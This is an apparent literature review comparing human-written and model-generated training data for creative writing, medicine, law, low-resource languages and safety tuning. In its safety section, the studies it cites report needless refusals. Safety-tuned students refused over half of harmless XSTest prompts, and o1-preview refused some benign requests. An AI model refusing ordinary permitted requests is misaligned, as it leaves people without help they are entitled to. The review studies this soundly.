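The strongest evidence that human prose is valuable training material comes from Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), who recruited 28 trained writers for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* Nearly all had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. They imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 per excerpt.

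The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. Each demonstration used the model-written description as the prompt and the author's passage as the answer. The training data excluded the passage that the writers had to recreate.

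The 28 writers and 131 lay readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt | Quality, experts (%) | Quality, lay readers (%) | Style, experts (%) | Style, lay readers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
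| Three models, prompted only | 17.3 | 56.0 | 28.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author's books | 62.2 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 80.0 |

Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of the quality comparisons when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI writing in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Lay readers preferred AI writing slightly less consistently than the abstract states. When the models had only a prompt, lay readers narrowly favoured the human excerpts on closeness to the author's style. Their 56% preference for AI writing on quality has a margin of error of about eight points.

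The two rows also cover different models and authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o won only 12% of its quality comparisons among the experts, so it improved more than the table suggests. But the second row is based on only 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones, so a few unusually good or bad excerpts could shift the result.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) appears to report the same experiment with a larger lay panel. The writers, authors, numbers of pairs, ethics approval and figures for agreement among experts all match. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe *Readers Prefer* as an analysis of a larger dataset. The two papers should therefore count as one experiment, not as a result and its replication.

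The larger panel of 516 lay readers changed one conclusion. With 131 lay readers, the difference between experts and lay readers was no longer statistically significant after fine-tuning, but with 516 the difference was significant. In the larger study, the fine-tuned model's text had an estimated 58% chance of winning a quality comparison among experts and 70% among lay readers.

### Expert and lay readers

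Lay readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One objected to "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's voice, specific images and subtext.

Experts also agreed with one another far more often than lay readers did. Their agreement was between 0.41 and 0.67, and the lay readers' was between 0.07 and 0.22 in the smaller panel, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But nearly all the experts came from American writing programmes, and several said in interviews that such programmes push students towards similar styles, so part of their agreement may reflect shared training.

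Earlier studies found a similar split between ordinary readers and experts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists one in which ordinary readers preferred AI text even to work by top writers, and two in which literary experts preferred work by professional writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

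Human training data appears more valuable when experts judge the writing than when lay readers do. Fine-tuning on the authors' books raised the share of quality judgments favoring the AI by 45 percentage points among experts but only 13 among lay readers. A developer who asked only lay readers could reasonably conclude that prompting was nearly good enough.

### What the result says about human text

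Fine-tuning on human prose evidently removed many of the habits that mark AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the excerpts that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none. The model did not appear to be copying, since the researchers found no verbatim phrases from the originals in its excerpts.

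But the experiment included no model trained on model-written prose. Fine-tuning also gave GPT-4o a single narrow task and, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompt had. Any of these changes could have contributed. A useful control would be to have Claude imitate each author from the same content descriptions and then train GPT-4o on the imitations. If experts still rejected the output, that would be much better evidence that the human prose mattered.

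The books also differ from the demonstrations that developers usually buy. Acclaimed authors wrote them over whole careers, and publishers selected and edited them. The study's closest equivalent to commissioned demonstrations is the 150 excerpts by the MFA writers, but the researchers didn't train a model on those. The fine-tuned model had another advantage in the style comparison because it had trained on everything the author had published, while the writers had 20 passages and whatever they had already read.

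It is unclear how much human text such training needs. Models trained on authors with more published work did not produce better imitations, which suggests that a small collection may be enough, but the researchers didn't test this by training on smaller samples of one author's work. The median training cost was $81 per author.

### Human and synthetic stories

Unlike a model fine-tuned to imitate one author, a general assistant has to write many kinds of fiction, and ordinary assistant training seems to reduce this variety. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared human stories with continuations by successive versions of a 32B OLMo model. After assistant training, shifts between themes became more uniform, strong emotions gave way to neutral ones, and the stories differed less in style. The gap between human and model writing was widest for professional literary fiction.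 As with the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, synthetic demonstrations may be only part of the cause.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) at Pageshift Entertainment avoided assistant training by starting from a 14B base model. They trained it on about 6,000 public-domain novels. Qwen3 models summarised each book into plans for its plot, chapters and scenes, and the 14B model learned to write the plans first and then the original text. The plans make up 39% of the tokens, and the loss includes them, so much of the training signal came from model-written text even though the prose was human-written.

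They tested first chapters on seven features drawn from narrative theory, such as whether characters respond to blocked goals. The model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Its chapters left an important mystery open 32.2% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the other two models. Language models extracted the evidence, and fixed rules decided whether a chapter passed, so the results don't show that readers preferred the chapters. The model also followed its own plans less closely as a book went on, scoring 73% for the first chapter and 51% for the last one tested.

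Other recent work on creative training data leaves the question of authorship open:

- *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains models on 18 million tokens of human fiction and then applies reinforcement learning, so the fiction is only one part of the method.
- *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026) compares datasets at an equal size of 2,000 examples and finds that covering more genres makes the output more novel, but relies on model judges.
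- *COIG-Writer* (2025) uses human raters and reports that specialised Chinese writing data needed about 12 general examples for each creative one before the gains became stable.

None of these studies asked readers to choose between matching models trained on human and synthetic stories. Zhu and colleagues trained models on both kinds of story, but compared them by their loss on human text.

Most of the material for a direct test already exists. Like *Beemo*, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* has a human text, a model's draft and a professional's edit for each prompt. It could support the same three-way experiment for prose, with experts and lay readers as judges. The human paragraphs would have an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o derived the prompts from them.

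Such a test would also help developers decide what to buy. Writers in the editing study received $100 for every 25 paragraphs, or $4 per paragraph, while Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for each original excerpt, which was often longer. At those rates, a thousand edited paragraphs would cost $4,000 and a thousand original excerpts $75,000.

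## Expert subjects, languages and cultures

A common argument for paying people to write demonstrations is that they have knowledge the generator lacks. This argument covers three weaknesses. A generator may lack the facts, write the language badly, or fail to meet its readers' needs even when its facts and language are good. Some of these weaknesses are disappearing faster than others as generators improve.

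### Doctors' answers as training data

In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on several medical datasets. ChatDoctor contains real conversations between patients and doctors, and MedQA contains multiple-choice exam questions. Models wrote the reasoning in Medical-o1 and ReasonMed. The researchers built their own dataset by having Qwen3-235B write questions and answers based on medical documents. The table shows the percentage of test questions each trained copy answered correctly.

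| Training data | Source of the answers | MMLU-Pro (health) | SuperGPQA (health) | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 46.0 | 28.1 | 65.9 | 51.5 |
| ChatDoctor | doctors | 16.5 | 21.2 | 85.4 | 21.9 |
| MedQA | exam answers | 13.5 | 34.6 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| ReasonMed | models | 55.0 | 28.0 | 79.8 | 23.6 |
| Medical-o1 | models | 60.5 | 27.3 | 73.9 | 58.8 |
| *OPTIMSYN* | Qwen3-235B | 57.0 | 38.3 | 80.7 | 58.8 |

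Fine-tuning on ChatDoctor's conversations with doctors lowered the student's MedQA score from 51.5% to 21.9%, roughly what a model would get by guessing. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased that much medical knowledge, so the student had probably stopped answering in the form the test requires. ReasonMed's model-written answers caused nearly the same drop. ChatDoctor also gave the best score of all on PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

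The synthetic dataset had an unusual advantage on MedQA. One model wrote instructions for turning each document into a question and answer, and the researchers rewarded it when the result looked useful for a set of validation questions. They estimated how useful a training example $z$ was for a validation question $z'$ as

$$\text{influence}(z, z') = \sum_i \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z'; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

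Here $\theta_i$ is the student's parameters after pass $i$ through the data, and $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass. The first term in the cosine is the gradient of the loss on the validation question, and $\Gamma$ is the step the training algorithm subtracts from the parameters after processing $z$. The cosine is positive when that step also lowers the loss on $z'$. In medicine, the validation questions were MedQA's official test questions, so Fan and colleagues tuned their dataset to one of the tests they report. Even so, the dataset only tied with Medical-o1 there. They also didn't match the datasets for size or answer length.

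Their humanities comparison contains almost no human-written answers. Like Peng and colleagues, they label WildChat's ChatGPT answers as human-written. They do the same with OpenHermes, although it is described as synthetic data in its full title.

For *HSS-Synth*, Peng and colleagues took web documents on subjects such as history and law and had Qwen3-30B-A3B write an instruction that each document could answer. The model then answered each instruction twice, once without the document and once with it in the prompt. The documents scored 50.75 on a quality rubric, the answers written without them 54.29 and the answers written with them 54.89. Greater length doesn't explain why the answers written with the documents scored higher than the documents, since they averaged 1,660 tokens and the documents 2,144.

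However, the documents were not written as answers, and a model had already cleaned them up. If Qwen3-30B-A3B applied the rubric here, as it did when selecting documents, it was also scoring its own writing. The researchers trained one student on the documents and another on the answers from memory, but they compared only how well each predicted the kind of text it was trained on. The documents were harder to predict, which doesn't show that the student learned less from them. In this pipeline, they were most useful as a source of facts and tone for the generator.

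### Giving the generator the facts

A generator that doesn't know a subject can work from a reference source. In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small generator, Qwen3-4B, access to MeSH, a public list of medical terms with definitions. For a single term, the generator received the definition and an aspect to ask about, such as adverse effects. For several terms, such as aspirin and chronic pain, it wrote a clinical case that connected them. If the case mentioned a new term, such as gastric ulcer, the next round included questions about it. The researchers kept a question only if the generator's original answer matched the one it gave most often when asked again.

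They then trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these examples, and it averaged 68.1% on five medical tests. The generator scored 62.5% with its reasoning mode off. A student trained on the same number of examples from Self-Instruct, which uses no reference source, scored 53.7%. The definitions explain only a small part of this gap, because the first student still scored 66.2% when the researchers left out the single-term questions.

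Li and colleagues also compared their data with four open-source medical datasets of 1,000 to 33,000 examples. A student model trained on the best of these scored 67.4%. Models had written most of the reasoning in those datasets, so the result provides little evidence about experts' answers.

These medical tests may be weak evidence of whether experts or models are better at teaching new facts. The base model scored 26.2% with a few examples in its prompt and 63.4% after training on 1,000 examples from another dataset. A thousand examples can't contain much medicine, so most of the gain probably came from learning to use what the model already knew. Experts might have a larger advantage on facts that are new to the model being trained, although training on such facts can also make it more likely to invent things.

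The survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 also generated most of the fine-tuning data for legal models, often from case documents, exams or legal advice websites. Some projects supplied the relevant statutes to reduce made-up law.

In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated questions and answers directly from German statutes. The questions ranged from what a clause says to realistic cases that require several sections, and every answer had to cite the law and section it relied on. A reviewing model that saw only the statute removed unsupported or repetitive pairs, leaving 23,905 of the 31,777 pairs. Training on the remaining pairs improved Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four German legal tests.

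Bashir and colleagues call such synthetic data a robust alternative to manual annotation, but they didn't train a model on lawyers' answers for comparison. They could have used GerLayQA, a dataset of laypeople's questions about German civil law with answers from experts, but avoided it because it came from a legal forum and its licence is debatable.

### Experts' answers compared with models'

Generators may already have the facts needed to answer common medical questions. In *Comparing Artificial Intelligence–Generated and Clinician-Created Personalized Self-Management Guidance*, a blinded study, experts rated GPT-4's advice for patients with knee osteoarthritis above clinicians' advice. GPT-4 averaged 5.31 out of 6 for accuracy and the clinicians 4.76, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference in completeness was much clearer, with GPT-4 scoring 51.7 out of 100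 and the clinicians 35.3. GPT-4 also scored higher for safety.

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* found that about 65% of participants preferred GPT-4o's answers about weight-loss surgery to answers physicians wrote without a model. Experts had supervised GPT-4o's answers, so the study partly compared physicians with and without a model's help. It did not train a student model on the answers.

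The human writer's expertise also matters. *ALFA* (2025) concerns the questions a clinician should ask a patient, and it uses posts from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, where members can upload their credentials. A judge model compared members' questions with those written by several trained models. Members with credentials won 50.5% of the comparisons, and other members won 35.9%. The two groups responded to different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that medical data written by non-experts could be worse than model output even where experts' data would be about as good.

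Stronger generators and better reference material are therefore reducing the shortage of facts in synthetic data for subjects with good written sources. Experts probably keep more of their advantage where the knowledge is unpublished, though none of these training studies tested that.

### Native speakers, translations and templates

A generator may write poorly in a language with little text online, even when its training data contained the facts needed to answer. The Aya project asked fluent speakers to supply the missing data. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and the project collected 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Contributors wrote 138,844 of these from scratch and produced the rest by editing existing ones.

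Contributors also gave examples from different sources a thumbs up or down. The average approval rate was about 81% for the examples they had written from scratch and 50% for xP3, a collection of older research tasks that researchers had put into templates. Contributors may have been generous when rating one another's work. Longer examples tended to get more approval (a correlation of 0.27), and the project had encouraged people to expand short answers. Edited answers were 25% longer on average than the versions they replaced.

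Some languages had very few contributors. One person supplied all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi ones, and in 12 languages the five most active contributors supplied everything. A model trained on such data may learn one person's habits along with the language.

*Aya Model* (2024) compared mixtures of native speakers' answers, templated tasks and translations. The researchers trained mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model covering 101 languages, on 25 million samples from each mixture. The last column is calculated from the 199,500 examples from native speakers they used.

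| Mixture | Native speakers' examples | Templated data | Translated data | Times each native example appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-heavy | 25% | 30% | 45% | 31 |
| Template-heavy | 20% | 50% | 30% | 25 |
| Translation-heavy | 10% | 20% | 70% | 13 |

The human-heavy mixture usually had the lowest average score. The researchers attribute this to repetition, which can make a model overfit, rather than to data quality. Repetition may be part of the reason, but the template-heavy mixture repeated the same examples almost as often and did best on multiple-choice and similar tests. The two mixtures also differed by only five percentage points in their share of native speakers' examples, so the result is weak evidence of those examples' value.

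GPT-4 compared the students' open-ended answers in five languages and preferred the translation-heavy student to the template-heavy one by 47% to 31%, although the translation-heavy student's training data had half the share of native speakers' examples. The researchers attribute this to the more fluid, open-ended datasets they had chosen to translate. In another experiment, they started with xP3 data and added templates, then translations, then native speakers' examples. Each addition improved the open-ended answers, and the improvement from the last is the study's best evidence that native speakers contributed something the other sources lacked.

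The translated data included 1.6 million translations of Dolly's human-written examples and 6.8 million examples with answers from Cohere's Command model, also translated from English. Comparing native with translated data therefore tests the effects of where and in what language the text originated, as well as whether a person wrote it.

### Human texts with generated instructions

Translated text often has simplified vocabulary and unidiomatic word order, a style that linguists call translationese. In *MURI*, Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024) avoided it in the answers by using texts that people had already written in each language, mostly from Wikipedia and other websites. They translated each text into English, asked a model what instruction the text could be answering, and translated only that instruction back into the original language. Together with some existing datasets, this produced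 2.2 million examples in 200 languages.

The researchers trained mT5 on the data for 101 of these languages and compared the resulting model with two other versions of mT5, mT0 and Aya. The new model scored 36.0% on a multilingual version of MMLU, compared with 31.5% for mT0, which was trained on xP3, and 37.3% for Aya. A judge model preferred the new model's open-ended answers to mT0's by 59% to 28%. Aya was trained on far more data, so its small lead on MMLU isn't strong evidence for translation.

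Köksal and colleagues then trained separate models for ten languages in which Aya had translations but no native speakers' examples. Adding the *MURI* data raised accuracy on a classification test from 35.1% to 37.2% and helped in nine of the ten languages. But the researchers took up to 15,000 examples from each source, so the combined datasets could be twice as large as the Aya data alone. In open-ended tests against human answers, the win rate rose only from 3.4% to 3.8%. Both sets of models wrote poorly, and the researchers suspect mT5 limited them.

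Native speakers of 13 languages checked 30 examples in each. For correct grammar and vocabulary, they gave the human-written texts 4.41 out of 5 and the machine-translated instructions 4.65. Many texts taken from web pages still contained stray headers, footers and advertisements. The translated instructions also had faults, so a good answer can be paired with a faulty question. One German text was about *Übersäuerung* (excess acid in the body), but its instruction also asked about *Übersättigung* (oversaturation).

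### Low-resource classification

In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) measured the human advantage directly, though on a simpler task. They trained small models to label texts by topic, sentiment or intent in 11 languages, from English and German to Welsh and Telugu, and to detect sarcasm in English. One training set contained human-labelled texts. For the other, they gave Llama 3 70B ten human examples and had it write new texts for each label. They repeated every experiment 20 times with different samples.

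| Training samples | Low- and medium-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | similar results | similar results |
| 400 | human data up to 10 points better | human data up to 5 points better |

These figures are for fine-tuning. When the researchers put the samples in a model's prompt instead, human data was better by about 4 points in the smaller languages and 2 in the larger ones.

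Poor language skill can't explain the whole gap, because there was also a gap in English and German, which Llama 3 writes well. Pecher and colleagues attribute the synthetic data's plateau to a lack of variety and note that they hadn't prompted the generator for more variety. The test texts also came from the same datasets as the human training texts, which favours human data in any language. If these problems add about as much to the gap in Welsh as in English, only around half of the ten-point Welsh gap comes from poor language skill.

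The study tests whether a student model learns to choose the right label, so it doesn't show how well the model would write a long answer. Clumsy grammar may do little harm to a topic classifier but would be obvious in a letter. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer generators may have narrowed the gap. Stronger generators have largely removed the language problem for English and German, but the evidence for small languages is too old to show how much of the problem remains.

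### Fluent and wrong for the reader

An invented example shows how an answer can fail without any mistake in the language. A tenant in Munich asks, in German, how to move out of a rented flat. The training answer is a translation of this English text:

I'd give your landlord 30 days' notice. An email is fine: "Hi Thomas, just letting you know that I'm moving out at the end of next month."

The German version reads smoothly, but a tenant in Germany normally has to give about three months' notice in a signed letter, not an ordinary email. The translator also has to choose between *du* and *Sie*, the informal and formal words for "you". The first name suggests *du*, which many landlords would find too familiar.

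The notice period is a missing fact. It is in the German Civil Code, so a generator working from the statute, as in Bashir and colleagues' method, could get it right. The tone is a matter of judgement, because a model can have learned the rule about *du* and *Sie* and still follow the English original. Allowing for who is asking also takes judgement. German speakers in Austria and Switzerland live under different tenancy laws, so a careful answer would state which country it applies to.

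How researchers score an answer determines which of these faults they find. A grammar check would find none of them. A lawyer would catch the notice period but might ignore the tone. In *MURI*'s ten-language test, the judge read English translations of the students' answers, which would hide a wrong choice between *du* and *Sie* because both become "you" in English.

The Aya project deliberately collected local material. Contributors wrote about the Igbo new yam festival, the Malay rice dish nasi lemak and a pigeon tower in the Iranian town of Meybod. These examples supply local facts, but the approval votes applied to each example as a whole. Raters in *MURI* scored grammar, vocabulary, completeness and whether the instruction matched the text, and mentioned idiom only in their comments. Neither project scored politeness or values separately.

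Some tests also leave out the hardest cases. Part of Aya's evaluation set consists of translated Dolly prompts that were chosen because they made sense across cultures, so they are unlikely to show where a local writer would do better. The set's 250 original prompts in each of seven languages are better suited to showing this.

### Putting local judgement into the prompt

Studies of patient messaging provide indirect evidence that good general answers still need local judgement. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of models that draft replies to patients. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies or better, and several studies found them more empathetic. But in real clinics, staff rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Several studies recommended giving the model more context,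 such as the patient's most recent assessment. A doctor who has seen the patient already has that information, but even a stronger model would have to be given it.

Experts can also contribute judgement without writing the answers. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, four clinicians reviewed sample questions generated by gpt-oss-120b and rewrote the prompts used to produce the final dataset. One change removed the requirement that questions be evidence-based, since only the answers need to be. A local speaker could similarly improve the prompts for the Munich tenant by specifying which country's law applies and that the generator should use *Sie* with landlords.

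An expert's instruction in the generator's prompt can improve thousands of answers, but only for problems the expert thought to mention. The clinicians' work in *MeditronFO* doesn't show how the results would compare with training on answers they had written themselves. A direct test would give one group of experts a fixed number of hours to write answers and another group the same number of hours to improve the generator's prompts.

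## Safety: human-written and model-revised answers to harmful requests

Developers also use demonstrations to teach an assistant how to respond when someone asks for help committing a crime or hurting someone. The right answer depends more on the developer's policy than on specialist knowledge. A developer can pay people to write safe answers, or have a model write or revise them under written rules. The main studies of these methods do not include the most direct test, which would be to train one copy of a model on people's safe answers and another on a model's answers to the same harmful prompts.

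### Constitutional revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model correct its own harmful answers, with people supplying little more than the rules. The supervised stage of their method has five steps:

1. The researchers gave a harmful prompt to a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app.
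2. They asked the model to criticise its answer against a written principle. The critique pointed out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They asked the model to rewrite the answer to remove the harmful content. The new version advised against the plan and warned of legal trouble.
4. They repeated the critique and revision until they had four revisions, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.
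5. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompt paired with the revised answers, leaving out the first answer and the critiques.

Crowd workers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. Revising the answer to each prompt four times produced about 731,000 demonstrations. The researchers added about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep the trained model useful.

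Crowd workers tested the students in conversations where two models answered each message and the worker picked the more helpful or more harmless answer. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The student trained on revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either model.

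In a second stage, reinforcement learning, a model chose the more harmless of two answers according to a principle. Training on those choices produced assistants that crowd workers rated more harmless than all three earlier ones.

No version of the model was trained on human-written safe answers. For the human-feedback model, people only chose between model-written answers. That model also went through reinforcement learning, while the model trained on revisions had only supervised fine-tuning, so the gap between them is little evidence about who should write demonstrations.

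The raters' instructions also favoured the constitutional models. The crowd workers whose choices trained the human-feedback model had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one. If the earlier workers had been given the same instructions, the human-feedback model might have learned a less evasive tone.

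### Safe answers from paid annotators

Trained annotators wrote both the harmful prompts and the safe answers for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). They worked from a list of risks, such as theft and unqualified medical advice, and a list of tricks, such as false premises and role play. Meta instructed them to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible.

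Meta stopped after a few thousand of these demonstrations and moved to preference data. It had noticed that the fine-tuned model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. But more detail doesn't necessarily make an answer safer. The model had also learned from the annotators' demonstrations, so their work helped make further demonstrations seem unnecessary.

Meta also used context distillation, which needs no human-written answers. It placed a short instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and had the model answer. It then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the model on what remained. If $c$ is the instruction, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer, the two steps are

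$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c, x), \qquad L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The model generates $y$ with the instruction in its context and is then trained to generate $y$ without it. For each prompt, a reward model's score determined whether the distilled answer was used.

Meta's safety evaluations are weak evidence that context distillation worked. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta ran them with a safety prompt in place. Context distillation is meant to make such a prompt unnecessary, so a proper test has to remove it.

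### Annotators' exposure to harmful text

Meta's annotators continued to deal with harmful material after they switched from writing answers to ranking them. They still had to write the prompts. At least one of the two answers was unsafe in 53% of the safety comparisons that Meta kept, and both were unsafe in 35%.

Bai and colleagues' method spares people from writing safe answers and from ranking harmful ones for training, but not from all contact with harmful text. They suggest that it may remove the need for "an army of human red teamers", people who try to trick a model into harmful output, and they call this work "rather unsavory". But crowd workers had done this work to produce the 42,496 human-written prompts, and others held similar conversations to test the finished models.

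### Needless refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many safe answers a model needs in its training data. They took 2,000 harmful questions from Anthropic's collection and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, mostly refusals. After reviewing the answers by hand, they added between 100 and 2,000 of them to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained LLaMA 7B on each mixture.

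With no safe answers in the training mixture, 44 of the student's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safe answers, or 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the responses substantially less harmful. General quality did not decline. The win rate against text-davinci-003 was 30.2% with no safe answers and 33.0% with 2,000.

These averages do not reflect a problem that appeared on 50 questions from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The student trained on 2,000 safe answers was needlessly cautious on more than half of them. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such prompts. If nearly every training prompt that mentions shooting or killing is paired with a refusal, a student can lower its loss by refusing whenever those words appear.

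Human-written refusals to the same 2,000 prompts could have caused the same problem, but some of the caution may have come from the generator. One training prompt asked for a list of the worst insults. A person might have answered it, but GPT-3.5 declined because it was "programmed to avoid using insulting language". Having people answer the same prompts would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the generator.

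Students also complied with harmful instructions more often when they were trained on the original questions, such as how to break into a house, than when they were trained on instructions, such as one to write a guide to breaking into a house. Most of the experiments used instructions.

*Llama 2* also reports that adding safety data left average helpfulness unchanged. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000, which greatly improved safety. However, an average can hide refusals of a few unusual requests. In the first Tülu study, Wang and colleagues suspected that their student models scored low on ToxiGen because the models had learned to refuse too often.

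The amount of safety data a model needs also depends on its other training, since even harmless demonstrations, such as those in the Dolly dataset, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that includes the model's reasoning in the demonstration. OpenAI gives a reasoning model with no safety training the relevant part of its safety policy in the prompt, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. A judge model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt, trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, and follows this with reinforcement learning.

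This resembles context distillation with a much longer instruction. The methods differ mainly in what the generator sees and what the student learns from.

| Method | What guides the generator | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional revision | one principle at a time | the revised answers |
| Context distillation | a short safety instruction | the answer |
| Deliberative alignment | the policy for that type of request | the reasoning and the answer |

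OpenAI argues that in constitutional AI, the principles are used to produce training data but the model is never taught them directly, so it must infer the rules from examples. In deliberative alignment, the reasoning refers to the policy, so the model learns the policy's contents and can apply them to a new request.

OpenAI's o1, trained this way, resisted more attempts to get around its safety training than GPT-4o and refused fewer of the harmless XSTest prompts. But the two models differ in much more than their safety data, so the comparison can't show how much the method contributed. It also didn't include human-written answers, which the method was designed to avoid.

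A small outside test in *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) was less favourable on needless refusals. Of 20 samples, o1-preview avoided unsafe output on 17 and GPT-4o on 13, but o1-preview needlessly refused two and GPT-4o none. Twenty samples are too few to settle which model is safer or which more often refuses needlessly.

### Tone and consistency

Reasoning about a policy did not make refusals consistent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same information about igniting a material used in fireworks, one worded neutrally and one that sounded more malicious. OpenAI's o3, which was also trained with deliberative alignment, answered the neutral request in full and refused the other.

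Yuan and colleagues therefore changed the demonstrations and the reward. Under the old method, the generator's instructions told it to decide whether to comply or refuse. The new instructions added a middle option, a general answer without dangerous details, and told the generator to include a reason and safe alternatives in any refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward became the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, each between 0 and 1:

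$$r = h \cdot s$$

As an example with invented scores, a detailed answer that breaks the policy might earn 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A refusal that suggests a safe alternative might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours it.

OpenAI tested the change on two versions of a model otherwise trained alike, using about 9,000 prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic. The new version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe on plainly malicious prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark.

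This is one of the few controlled comparisons of safety training, but models wrote the demonstrations for both versions. It shows that refusals can differ greatly in tone even when the same type of author writes them. Instructions for constitutional revision also specify different styles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) told its reviser to keep answers "short and clear", whereas one of Anthropic's revision instructions calls for a polite response to the user's problematic assumptions. Models trained on the two sets of revisions would probably sound different.

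Written rules can also make a model follow a particular policy more closely. In *SpecAlign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made ten small policies of 8 to 13 rules each from OpenAI's published rules for its models. For each policy, one model tried to provoke another into breaking a rule. When it succeeded, the model to be trained wrote a compliant answer with the rules in its prompt, and the two answers became a preference pair. Training on 277 to 720 pairs per policy, plus some Alpaca demonstrations, raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-4o mini judged compliance, and people wrote none of the answers.

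The choice of rules also matters. *Statutory AI* (2026) compared revisions based on a constitution with revisions based on laws, but did not train a student model on either. Two judge models gave the law-based revisions a passing score more often, whichever model did the revising.

People working from a shared policy may interpret it differently. Meta found that demonstrations from different annotation companies led to markedly different model performance, though it did not report this for safety data. A model given the policy in its prompt might apply it more consistently, but it could also repeat the same misreading in every answer. None of these studies compared how consistently people and models follow the same safety policy.

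### Faults that come from the reviser

A model can introduce new faults when it revises answers. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions still usually removed most of the harm. In one example, the user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The fourth critique was written as if the reader might be a young child and criticized the mention of legal consequences, so the fourth revision dropped the earlier statement that theft is illegal. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique made little difference to harmlessness.

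The method has worked less well on smaller open models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated it with Llama 3 8B, using about 10,000 revised answers for SFT and 5,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o for DPO. The share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on MT-Bench, the set of two-turn conversations, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

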